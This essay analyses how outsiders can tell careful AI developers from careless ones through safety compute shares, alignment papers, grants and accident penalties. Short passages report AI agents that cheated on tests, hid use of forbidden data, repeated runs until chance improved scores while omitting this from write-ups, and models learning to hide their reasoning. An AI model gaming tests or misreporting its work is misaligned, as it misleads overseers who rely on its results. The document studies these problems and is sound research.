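The example also assumes that neither developer has idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, and its illustrative disclosure lists 7% as idle. If the careless developer has that much idle research capacity, it can give all of it to safety with no delay, and then 5.8% of its working chips as well.

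A careful developer might instead have so few chips that it is turning customers away, and need a more efficient model so badly that a day's delay would cost it, say, $75 million.

| Situation | Careful developer stops at | Careless developer stops at | Standards that only the careful developer meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips, all in use | 11.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% to 11.2% |
| Careless developer has 7% idle | 11.2% | 12.4% | None |
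| Careful developer short of chips | 4.7% | 5.8% | None |

In the last case, outsiders who asked for 5% would end up trusting only the careless developer.

A well-functioning rental market for chips would weaken the signal even if nobody had idle chips. Developers will rent more chips until another one isn't worth the rent. A developer in a hurry will end up with more chips than a patient one, but using one of them for safety will cost both developers the same, which is the chip's rent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A rich developer could therefore try to rent chips that others are using, although the current users may want a high price to give them up. The compute a developer reserves for safety should be most informative when developers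 can't quickly buy or rent more.

The source of the extra safety compute also matters. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that divides its compute among capability research (making models more powerful), safety research and customers. Gan points out that taking the extra safety compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. A careless developer with little to lose in current sales could add safety compute this way without slowing down. To learn how much a developer values speed, outsiders would have to check that its capability research had shrunk as well as that its safety research had grown.

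However, the safety compute that reveals most about a developer may protect the public hardly any better than the kind that reveals little. In Gan's baseline simulation, safety research that takes compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

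### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, but one of the six said the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

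Nobody seems to have settled how to calculate the 20%. The same person told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth. The pledge also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could keep it while safety's share of its total compute fell. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after three.

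In a later letter, OpenAI said the commitment was to AI safety, not to Superalignment in particular. On that reading, the company could count other teams' work towards the 20% and would have until July 2027 to reach it.

The evidence that Superalignment itself was short of compute is fairly good. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In a 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, Tech Brew put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

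The reason for the shortage is less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI may have meant its promise and then changed if the five are right, which is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, but the pledge looks more like imitation if the other source is right.

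The outcome of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is little evidence of whether Superalignment got its chips, because the dispute was about the company's purpose and profits. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims.

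As a signal, the pledge was close to cheap talk, because a careless developer could have made the same announcement. OpenAI gave up nothing by announcing it, and any goodwill came at once, while the chips were to be provided over four years in data centres that no outsider could inspect.

### Anthropic's 6% estimate

A measured share of compute is better evidence than a pledge, because the developer has already used that compute for safety. Anthropic published such a measurement on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July.

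If Greenblatt's formula is about right, giving up 6% of research compute delays a year's work by roughly ten days. Whether a careless company would accept that delay depends on how much a day is worth to it and how much it would gain from looking careful, and outsiders don't know either of these things.

Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so the share of compute used for safety doesn't measure the company's total effort, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This reasonable caution also applies to comparisons between companies. A developer whose safety researchers mostly do theoretical work will look worse than one whose researchers run large experiments, and a developer that only wants to look good can run larger experiments than it needs.

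The shares of compute reported for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic are not directly comparable. The 1% to 2% reported for OpenAI's Superalignment was one team's share, whereas Anthropic's 6% covers safety work across the company and is a share of a total that excludes compute for customers. Financial data can supply some of the missing totals. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into categories that include research compute and other compute, but it has no category for safety.

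### What a compute share leaves open

Outsiders can compare two developers' safety shares only if they know what each is a share of. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure, serving customers takes 19% of compute, safeguard classifiers (models that screen for misuse) take 4%, capability research takes 64% and other research takes 4%. If all the other research is about safety, the company could truthfully report that safety takes 4% of its compute or 6% of its research compute. If it also counted the classifiers as both safety work and research, it could report 11% of its research compute without changing how it uses any of it.

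Safety research is harder to define. Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it sell better, so a developer can describe the same experiment as safety research or as product development. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the reverse problem. They want to limit capability research, so they need a definition that companies can't evade by redescribing their work. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else.

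Someone who judges a developer's care by its safety compute could follow the same rule and count every doubtful project as capability research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions would then not count as safety. This would understate the safety shares of some honest developers, but it would also make it much harder for an imitator to inflate its own share.

The choice of period can matter just as much. If safety research uses 4 units of compute every week, while capability research uses 76 during a big training run and 36 between runs, safety's share is 5% during the run and 10% between runs. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked a flattering week in July, but a developer could. Averaging over a full year would prevent this, or an auditor could pick the weeks at random.

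Giving safety researchers old chips can also mislead outsiders. If the researchers get 20% of a company's chip-hours, but on chips a quarter as fast as the rest, they have less than 6% of its computing power. The report about Superalignment's hardware suggests that this is a practical concern.

Finally, somebody has to check the safety share that a developer reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor must confirm both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. The second task is easy to overlook, but a developer that trains its next model in an undeclared data centre understates its total compute and so overstates its safety share.

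In the longer version of Larsen and Dean's proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026), also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, companies would log each job for auditors, recording the type of chip, the hours it ran, who started it, and the model and data involved. Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method would withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but they argue that with further measures auditors could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to verify a deep cut in capability research. But if the 6% means six percentage points of a company's compute, a developer that does no safety research could pass for one that devotes as large a share of its compute to it as Anthropic does.

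Checking Anthropic's own estimate would be simpler. A Korean summary of the company's analysis, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), suggests that Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions alongside the figures and let someone take a random sample of the compute and rerun the classifier on it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to its internal risk teams', and have them monitor measures like this one.

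An outside check can still leave the public unable to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access and could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Checking the share of compute reserved for safety should cause less trouble, since an auditor can confirm one percentage without describing the experiments behind it.

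### A legal minimum

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although the comparison is loose because research budgets cover staff as well as compute.

If governments required developers to reserve at least a third of their compute for safety, careful and careless developers would both have to comply, so only what they gave beyond the minimum could distinguish them. In the example of two developers with the same chips, giving up a third of them delays the next model by 73 days. Each might then give still more to win the $600 million reward, the careless one up to 36.6% and the careful one up to 39.6%. Outsiders would have a range of 3 percentage points in which to set a threshold that only the careful developer would meet, compared with 5.4 points without the law, because each further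 chip is harder to spare once a third are gone. Outsiders would also no longer see what developers would have given voluntarily, since a company that would have given 10% and one that would have given 1% would both report a third.

None of this is a reason to oppose a minimum meant to increase safety research. A developer that gives up chips on its own falls behind its rivals, but if all developers give up the same share, their ranking stays the same, so the law may hurt each company much less than acting alone would. Gan also finds that little is lost by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well the safety technology will work, unless the safety work also advances capability.

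It is unclear how much extra safety research the law would produce, since a developer can reach one third partly by shrinking the rest of its research. In Larsen and Dean's second illustrative disclosure, the company moves most of its capability research compute to serving customers. Capability research falls to 19% of all compute and other research rises to 11%. Other research then makes up about 37% of research compute, up from 6%, although the number of chips it uses less than triples.

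A minimum would also make misreporting more tempting. If its rivals did not slow down, the careless developer in the example would lose about $4.4 billion by actually giving up a third of its chips. It would therefore have far more to gain from relabelling ordinary research as safety work than when only a reputation worth $600 million was at stake.

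## Published alignment papers

An outsider needs a company's cooperation to find out how it uses its chips, but anyone can read its alignment papers. The Future of Life Institute counts such papers in its July 2026 index, partly because it thinks companies that share safety findings "signal a commitment to safety that goes beyond proprietary interests". By Spence's condition, a long list of papers is evidence of that commitment only if the same list would cost a careless developer more.

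| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 for his website, AI Lab Watch. The institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added entries for xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies. A paper qualifies if it could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, for example by explaining how models work internally, removing dangerous knowledge from them or testing them for dangerous abilities. The list leaves out capability research, papers on hallucinations, and model cards (the reports that companies publish with new models). These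 criteria concern only a paper's subject, so a landmark result and a minor one each count as one paper.

The size of Anthropic's lead depends on the starting year. Google DeepMind published almost twice as many papers as Anthropic in 2023, but since the start of 2024 Anthropic has published 39, Google DeepMind 27 and OpenAI 26.

### Counting papers and measuring shares

A count also does not account for how much a developer publishes in total. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimated the share of each company's publications that concerned safety. Finke collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's blog and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. He then used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from the title alone the probability that each work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability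 to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

Anthropic's share was falling, OpenAI's was rising, and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly. Finke thought people who judged only by recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

The safety share of Anthropic's publications could fall even though its safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 in the institute's figures, if its other publications grew faster. Finke suggests that the people behind products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more. A reader also pointed out, in the comments on a cross-posted copy of the study, that Finke's program had searched only Anthropic's main research page and missed the many safety posts on its separate alignment blog. The ranking of the three companies would be uncertain even without this gap, because their confidence intervals overlapped or nearly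 did.

Another commenter made the more damaging objection that the leading developers keep secret most of their work on making language models more capable, so nobody can calculate safety's share of all their research from what they publish. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers safety's share of its publications regardless of how it treats safety.

Secrecy can even make a developer look more careful, by raising the share of its published papers that are about safety. Suppose a company writes 10 safety papers and 90 others in a year. If it publishes them all, the share is 10%. If it keeps 80 of the others secret to protect its lead, the share rises to 50%, though its research is the same. A count of safety papers at least avoids this problem.

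### The cost of a convincing paper

A good alignment paper requires skilled researchers, a strong model for them to study, and readers who can tell it from a bad one.

AI developers can afford the researchers who write alignment papers. If each paper takes ten people a full year, at the $555,000 salary of OpenAI's safety job, and uses $1 million of computing power, it costs $6.55 million, probably far more than most papers do. Anthropic's 20 papers from 2025 would then have cost $131 million, less than a quarter of the $600 million that a reputation for care is worth in the running example. Suppose a careful developer pays 60% as much per paper as a less careful one, the same ratio as for each point of research budget in that example. Then only a standard between about 92 and 152 papers would separate the two types. Anthropic, the most prolific publisher in the index, took over three years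 to produce half of the lower number.

Limited access to strong models is an obstacle for universities. Anthropic and OpenAI offer outside researchers free use of their models, usually worth about $1,000, and reserve deeper access for a few testers. But a careless developer has strong models of its own, so limited access doesn't stop it from imitating a safer one. Giving outsiders access can also count in favour of companies that publish nothing. DeepSeek has no papers in the index, but anyone, including outside researchers, can download and study its models and intermediate versions from training.

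Readers who recognise weak work are the best protection against careless developers imitating safer ones, because they force a careless developer to pay for good work. But conference reviewers are not very reliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

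A developer can get weak papers accepted by submitting many of them. Suppose a sound paper costs $1 million to produce and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while a weak one costs $20,000 and has a 5% chance. On average, a careful developer would spend $2 million per accepted paper and a careless one $400,000, even though reviewers are ten times as likely to accept the sound paper. The careless developer would get about 19 rejections for every acceptance, which would expose its strategy if anyone saw them, but developers don't have to disclose rejections.

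Publishing plausibly has a lower net cost for a careful developer than for a careless one. Rivals can use published findings to make their own systems safer, and only the careful developer values the harm this prevents. In the running example, the careful developer's net cost of $60 million a point already allows for $20 million of harm prevented in its own systems. If publication prevents as much harm again at other companies, that cost falls to $40 million and the range of workable standards widens from 6–10 points to 6–15. This only happens if the findings are good enough for rivals to use.

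### The right to publish

Researchers may accept lower pay in exchange for permission to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested this on biologists by comparing different job offers to the same person. Employers that let their scientists pursue and publish their own research offered less money, and this held when he left out academic jobs. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person. Comparing different people's salaries would have been misleading because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

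If alignment researchers also accept lower pay in exchange for being allowed to publish, the savings offset part of the cost of publishing. But any employer that allows publication gets these savings, whatever its motives. Suppose they come to $10 million a point for both developers. Net costs then fall to $50 million a point for the safer developer and $90 million for the other, and the range of workable standards moves from 6–10 points to about 6.7–12. As with research that improves the product, published alignment work can still distinguish the safer developer, but outsiders have to require more of it.

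The discount would favour the careful developer if researchers valued the right to publish bad news. A careless developer could promise recruits that right, but its staff would find out the promise was false when a manager first blocked an awkward result. Finke mentions that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seemed to report more difficulty than those elsewhere in getting resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand and comes from an unstated number of acquaintances. If it is accurate, Google DeepMind's staff do more safety research than its 40 papers show, but outsiders can't tell what the company held back.

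### Grants to outside researchers

Developers can also pay others to do the research. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies.

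These grants may pay for valuable work, but they are easier to imitate than papers. A donor needs no safety researchers of its own, and if it gives to a fund that somebody else runs, it doesn't need to know which projects are good. OpenAI's $7.5 million would cover the salaries of about 13 people for a year at $555,000 each. It is a little over 1% of the reward in the running example, so any rich firm could match it and still gain far more than it spent.

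A company can more easily fund outside researchers for appearances than give them access to its models. If it suspects its models are faulty, it has a reason to send money but refuse access, because outsiders who can examine the models closely may find the faults. Google DeepMind says the researchers it funds may also get access to its models and research infrastructure, subject to agreements.

### AI narrows the cost gap

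AI tools reduce the effort of producing papers for everyone. Whether that weakens the signal depends on who saves more. Federico Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* models AI as a replacement for manual work, though the sender still has to edit or check its output. In the model, weak senders save more per unit because manual work takes them more effort.

Suppose the tool has no membership fee and can help with as much work as a sender wants to produce. Being taken for a strong sender is worth 1, and outsiders can judge ability only from the work.

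| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sender's cost per unit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strong sender's cost per unit | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Output needed to deter the weak sender | 1 | 2 |
| Strong sender's total bill | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Most the strong sender would produce | 1.67 | 2.86 |

To deter the weak sender, the strong one has to produce so much that copying it would cost the full reward. Without AI that takes 1 unit. When the weak sender's cost halves, it takes 2. The strong sender's unit cost has fallen too, but by less than half, so its total bill rises from 0.6 to 0.7. In general,

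strong sender's bill = reward × (strong sender's unit cost / weak sender's unit cost).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If AI had halved both costs, the strong sender would have produced twice as much at the same total cost of 0.6.

The signal still works in this example as long as outsiders raise their standard. Before AI arrived, they could rightly trust any sender who produced 1.5 units of work. Now weak senders can produce that much for 0.75, so both kinds of sender will.

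A membership fee can change the outcome because weak senders find the tool worth buying at a lower output. With a fee of 0.1 and the same unit costs, a weak sender buys the tool once it produces 0.2 units, and a strong one only at 0.4. Between those amounts, each extra unit costs the weak sender 0.5 and the strong one, still working by hand, 0.6, so a little more output no longer suggests strength. The strong sender's cost advantage doesn't return to its level at 0.2 units until output reaches about 0.53, and raising output that far costs it about 0.17. If nine in ten senders are strong, the evaluator already thinks anyone who produces 0.2 units is 90% likely to be strong, and full recognition would add only 0.1. Since that is less than the extra cost, strong senders produce 0.2 units like everyone else, and the evaluator learns nothing from their output.

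*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rising standards using a different model. Workers differ in ability, and their early work both shows their skill and increases it. They can also buy AI output that employers cannot distinguish from their own. When less able workers buy it, more able ones have to submit more to stay ahead. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able buy none and work harder than they did before it existed, while workers of middling ability do some of the work themselves and buy the rest. As the price of AI approaches zero, effort collapses, and apart from a common starting wage, even the most able end up with no more than the least able.

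Whether workers in this model gain or lose from access to AI depends on whether their work is useful in itself. If the work is valuable only as a signal, like a student's exam answers, no worker gains in the equilibrium where employers can still rank everyone. If the work is useful and AI is cheap enough, all workers gain. Alignment papers can be useful, so many sound AI-written ones might make the public safer even as they become poor evidence about the companies that publish them. However, a company that relies on AI to write its papers may not build up much of the expertise it will need when its own model misbehaves.

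Some evidence from hiring fits both models. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite research by Cui and colleagues, who estimated that the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a reply weakened by half after an AI writing tool became available. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories.

Both models describe individuals, so applying them to companies is an inference. Unlike a job applicant, an AI developer owns the tool. It pays its models' running costs but no membership fee, which suggests that the example without a fee is the closer match. But a developer may have to build a system of agents, monitors and tests before its models can do useful research, and that initial expense would work much like a fee.

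### How much alignment research AI can do

AI can now do some alignment research very cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents retrain small models to correct ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on several tests and rejected methods that made it significantly less capable. The best methods worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

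The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. These ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the maximum of 48 hours would cost about $960, or about $6 for each of the roughly 150 methods they tried, excluding the cost of chips.

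The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results, and the best of 150 noisy scores usually overstates true performance. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The results still show that a careless developer could obtain useful results on measurable faults for very little money.

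AI has done much worse on questions that can't be reduced to a score. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model is working with unfamiliar data. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors gave the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented weak negative results as findings. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when it attempted one of the questions.

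Those authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. But Epoch AI got a similar result with an objective score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training technique as good as a published human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after allowing for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models that had probably seen the published technique in their training data still did not fully match it.

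People seem to be most useful in deciding what to study. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested AI agents at creating benchmarks and found that humans still played a pivotal part in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but the findings are compatible because people had already chosen the faults and tests in that study. A careless developer might therefore be able to cheaply improve its scores on known problems but still need good researchers to identify new ones.

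That difference may not last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. By then, the models that failed in July had successors.

### Unchecked papers

AI has also made it easier to publish false claims. Both models in Epoch AI's test repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully. Chen and colleagues' monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden test data.

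Checking costs money, and a careless developer can skip it. This could reverse Vaccari's assumption that the strong sender always spends less than the weak one on editing AI output. Suppose the careful developer pays 0.35 per unit of AI-assisted research because it checks everything, while the careless one pays 0.2 and publishes its work unchecked. With a reward of 1, the careful developer will produce at most about 2.9 units and the careless one up to 5. No standard would then admit only the careful developer, and a standard of 4 units would admit only the careless one.

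*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in automated alignment research will probably be harder to identify than errors in people's work. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe. More research doesn't necessarily help, because many of the results may share the same hidden mistake, as when fifty papers rely on one faulty test.

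AI can also help readers. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats. A regulator could run such reviewers over a developer's whole output for little money, but could not rely on them alone, because *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents are not good enough at locating cheating in automated research.

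### Quantity and quality

The number of papers was never strong evidence of care, and it is getting weaker as AI makes papers easier to produce. Quality is better evidence, but someone has to assess it. The most thorough method is probably the one Kirgis and colleagues used, in which experts who have spent months on a question review the work in detail. This takes days per paper, so they could study only two.

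An outsider can examine a random sample of a developer's papers instead of all of them. If half the papers are unsound, a sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one unsound paper. The outsider should choose the sample, because a careless developer could easily pay for five excellent papers and submit those.

Checks by outsiders could also reduce what a careful developer has to spend. In the example with AI, it pays 0.7 to produce 2 units of work. Suppose it instead supplies half of the necessary deterrence by letting outsiders repeat its experiments, and that passing these checks costs it only 0.2 for every 1 that a careless developer would have to pay. The careful developer then needs only 1 unit of published work, and its total cost falls to 0.45 (0.1 for the checks and 0.35 for the work).

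Even excellent papers are better evidence of a developer's skill than of its motives, because a careless developer can ignore what its researchers find. As with safety work that reduces sales, papers that hurt the company publishing them are likely to be the best evidence of motive, such as a paper reporting a serious fault in a product the company still sells.

OpenAI made a mild disclosure of this kind. It has warned developers to be careful about rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning during training, because the model may learn to hide what it is doing. It later reported that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning of some of its released models, to a limited extent. By then OpenAI had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage, so the admission probably did it little harm. The disclosure appeared in a system card, OpenAI's name for a model card,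 so it would not have added to the company's 28 papers.

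## Sunk spending compared with costs that fall on careless developers

By the time anyone reads a developer's alignment papers, the developer has already paid for them. How careful it is afterwards doesn't change the amount it spent. By contrast, the cost of a promise to pay damages when a system hurts someone depends on what the developer does next.

Political scientists who study threats between countries have long made this distinction. In 1997 James Fearon separated sunk-cost signals, which the sender pays for up front, from signals that tie the sender's hands, which cost nothing unless the sender backs down. Quek (2020) argued in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these signals are defined by when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on its later conduct. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging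 Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in 2023.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |
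| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public commitments to test models |

A developer's past safety spending and the chip-hours its safety researchers have used are sunk costs. A standing safety team is an installment cost, because most of the salaries are still to come. Quek distinguishes installments that the sender can't escape from those it can stop paying. A safety team is the second kind, as was the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised to Superalignment. Quek notes that a sender may also have to tie its hands before anyone believes it will keep paying. For example, a developer could sign a five-year contract with outside testers that carries a large cancellation fee.

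Reducible costs can separate careful developers from careless ones even when both pay the same prices. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities, and builds a $700 million laboratory for the purpose. A careful developer will run the tests, and having the laboratory saves it $500 million on them later, so its net cost is $200 million. A careless developer that intends to skip the tests saves nothing. It would be paying $700 million for a reputation worth $600 million, the figure in the running example. (This assumes that the laboratory is no use for developing products.)

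Most real signals mix several kinds of cost, as Quek stresses. A safety team also creates a contingent cost, because its members may resign and tell the public what they saw.

### A penalty that careless developers expect to pay more often

Suppose a developer promises to pay $1 billion if one of its systems causes a serious accident. If a careful developer has a 5% chance of such an accident and a careless one has a 30% chance, the promise costs the careful developer $50 million on average and the careless one $300 million. The careless developer's expected cost is six times as high, even if safety research costs both the same. It can't reduce that cost by relabeling its engineers as safety researchers, because the cost depends on accidents.

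In the running example, though, a $1 billion penalty is too small to work alone. The careless developer would accept an expected cost of $300 million to gain $600 million. If *F* is the penalty, *p* the chance of having to pay it and *V* the reward for being believed, separation requires

*V* / *p*(careless) ≤ *F* ≤ *V* / *p*(careful).

The penalty therefore has to be between $2 billion and $12 billion. This range is proportionally much wider than the 6 to 10 points of research budget in the original example, so outsiders could misjudge the figures badly and still set a penalty that works.

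A $1 billion penalty can still help if outsiders also look at research spending. Suppose each point of the research budget costs both developers $100 million. After the expected penalty, the careless developer has $300 million of the reward left, enough for 3 points, and the careful one has $550 million, enough for 5.5 points. If outsiders asked for both the promise and 4 points of safety research, only the careful developer would provide them, even though research spending alone could not have separated the two.

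This works only if the developer takes on the penalty voluntarily. If the law imposes the same $1 billion penalty on everyone, the careless developer faces it whether or not it has a safety team, so the law doesn't make the team more expensive to imitate. The law does give the careless developer a reason to prevent accidents, since cutting its chance of one from 30% to 5% would save it $250 million on average. If prevention costs less than that, a purely selfish developer will become as safe as the careful one. Outsiders then can't tell the two developers' motives apart, but they have less need to because both are equally safe.

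Bankruptcy limits how much a penalty can deter a developer. A developer that owns $500 million can't pay a $1 billion penalty, so the careless developer's expected cost would be $150 million instead of $300 million. If it owns less than $2 billion, including what it gains from its reputation, no penalty is large enough to deter it. Outsiders could ask for the money in advance and return it if nothing goes wrong, but this would also exclude careful start-ups that can't raise it.

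Insurance would cover the payment but might remove the signal. If insurers can't tell the two types apart and there are equal numbers of each, they have to charge everyone about $175 million to break even, so the careful developer pays as much as the careless one. To preserve the signal, insurers would have to inspect developers closely enough to charge them different premiums, and the premiums themselves would then be useful evidence of which developers are careful.

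No penalty can match the harm from the worst accidents, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. If an AI system killed most people, there might also be no court left to enforce a penalty.

Late discovery weakens penalties too. If the payment comes ten years after the reward, and managers discount future costs at 10% a year, the careless developer's $300 million shrinks to about $116 million. The smallest penalty that deters carelessness rises from $2 billion to about $5.2 billion. Managers who expect to have left by then may discount the penalty even more heavily.

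A penalty that looks frightening today may also look small by the time it is due. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A state that expects AI to give it overwhelming power could falsely promise restraint, then break the promise once it has that power. Similarly, a careless developer that expects to be worth many trillions of dollars might readily agree to a $12 billion penalty.

### How observers judge costly signals

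Quek tested whether people find the four kinds of signal believable. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them that a country had threatened war unless another withdrew from disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

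| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low sunk cost added no credibility. The rating was slightly lower than for a costless threat, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). A high sunk cost raised the rating by 0.85 points, which was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Tied hands followed the same pattern with a smaller rise. High installment costs were not significantly more convincing than no cost, perhaps because people discounted future payments. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both the low and high levels.

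If customers judge AI developers in the same way, a modest safety budget earns no trust and a very large one earns a good deal. But Spence's condition requires the signal to be more expensive for a bluffer, and Quek's participants didn't know whether it would have been. They gave credit for expense alone, and customers who do the same could also trust a careless developer with enough cash.

People can also underrate a signal. In earlier experiments by Quek, some senders were randomly assigned more resolve than others. The resolute senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying it was informative, but receivers backed down just as often when the sender had not paid.

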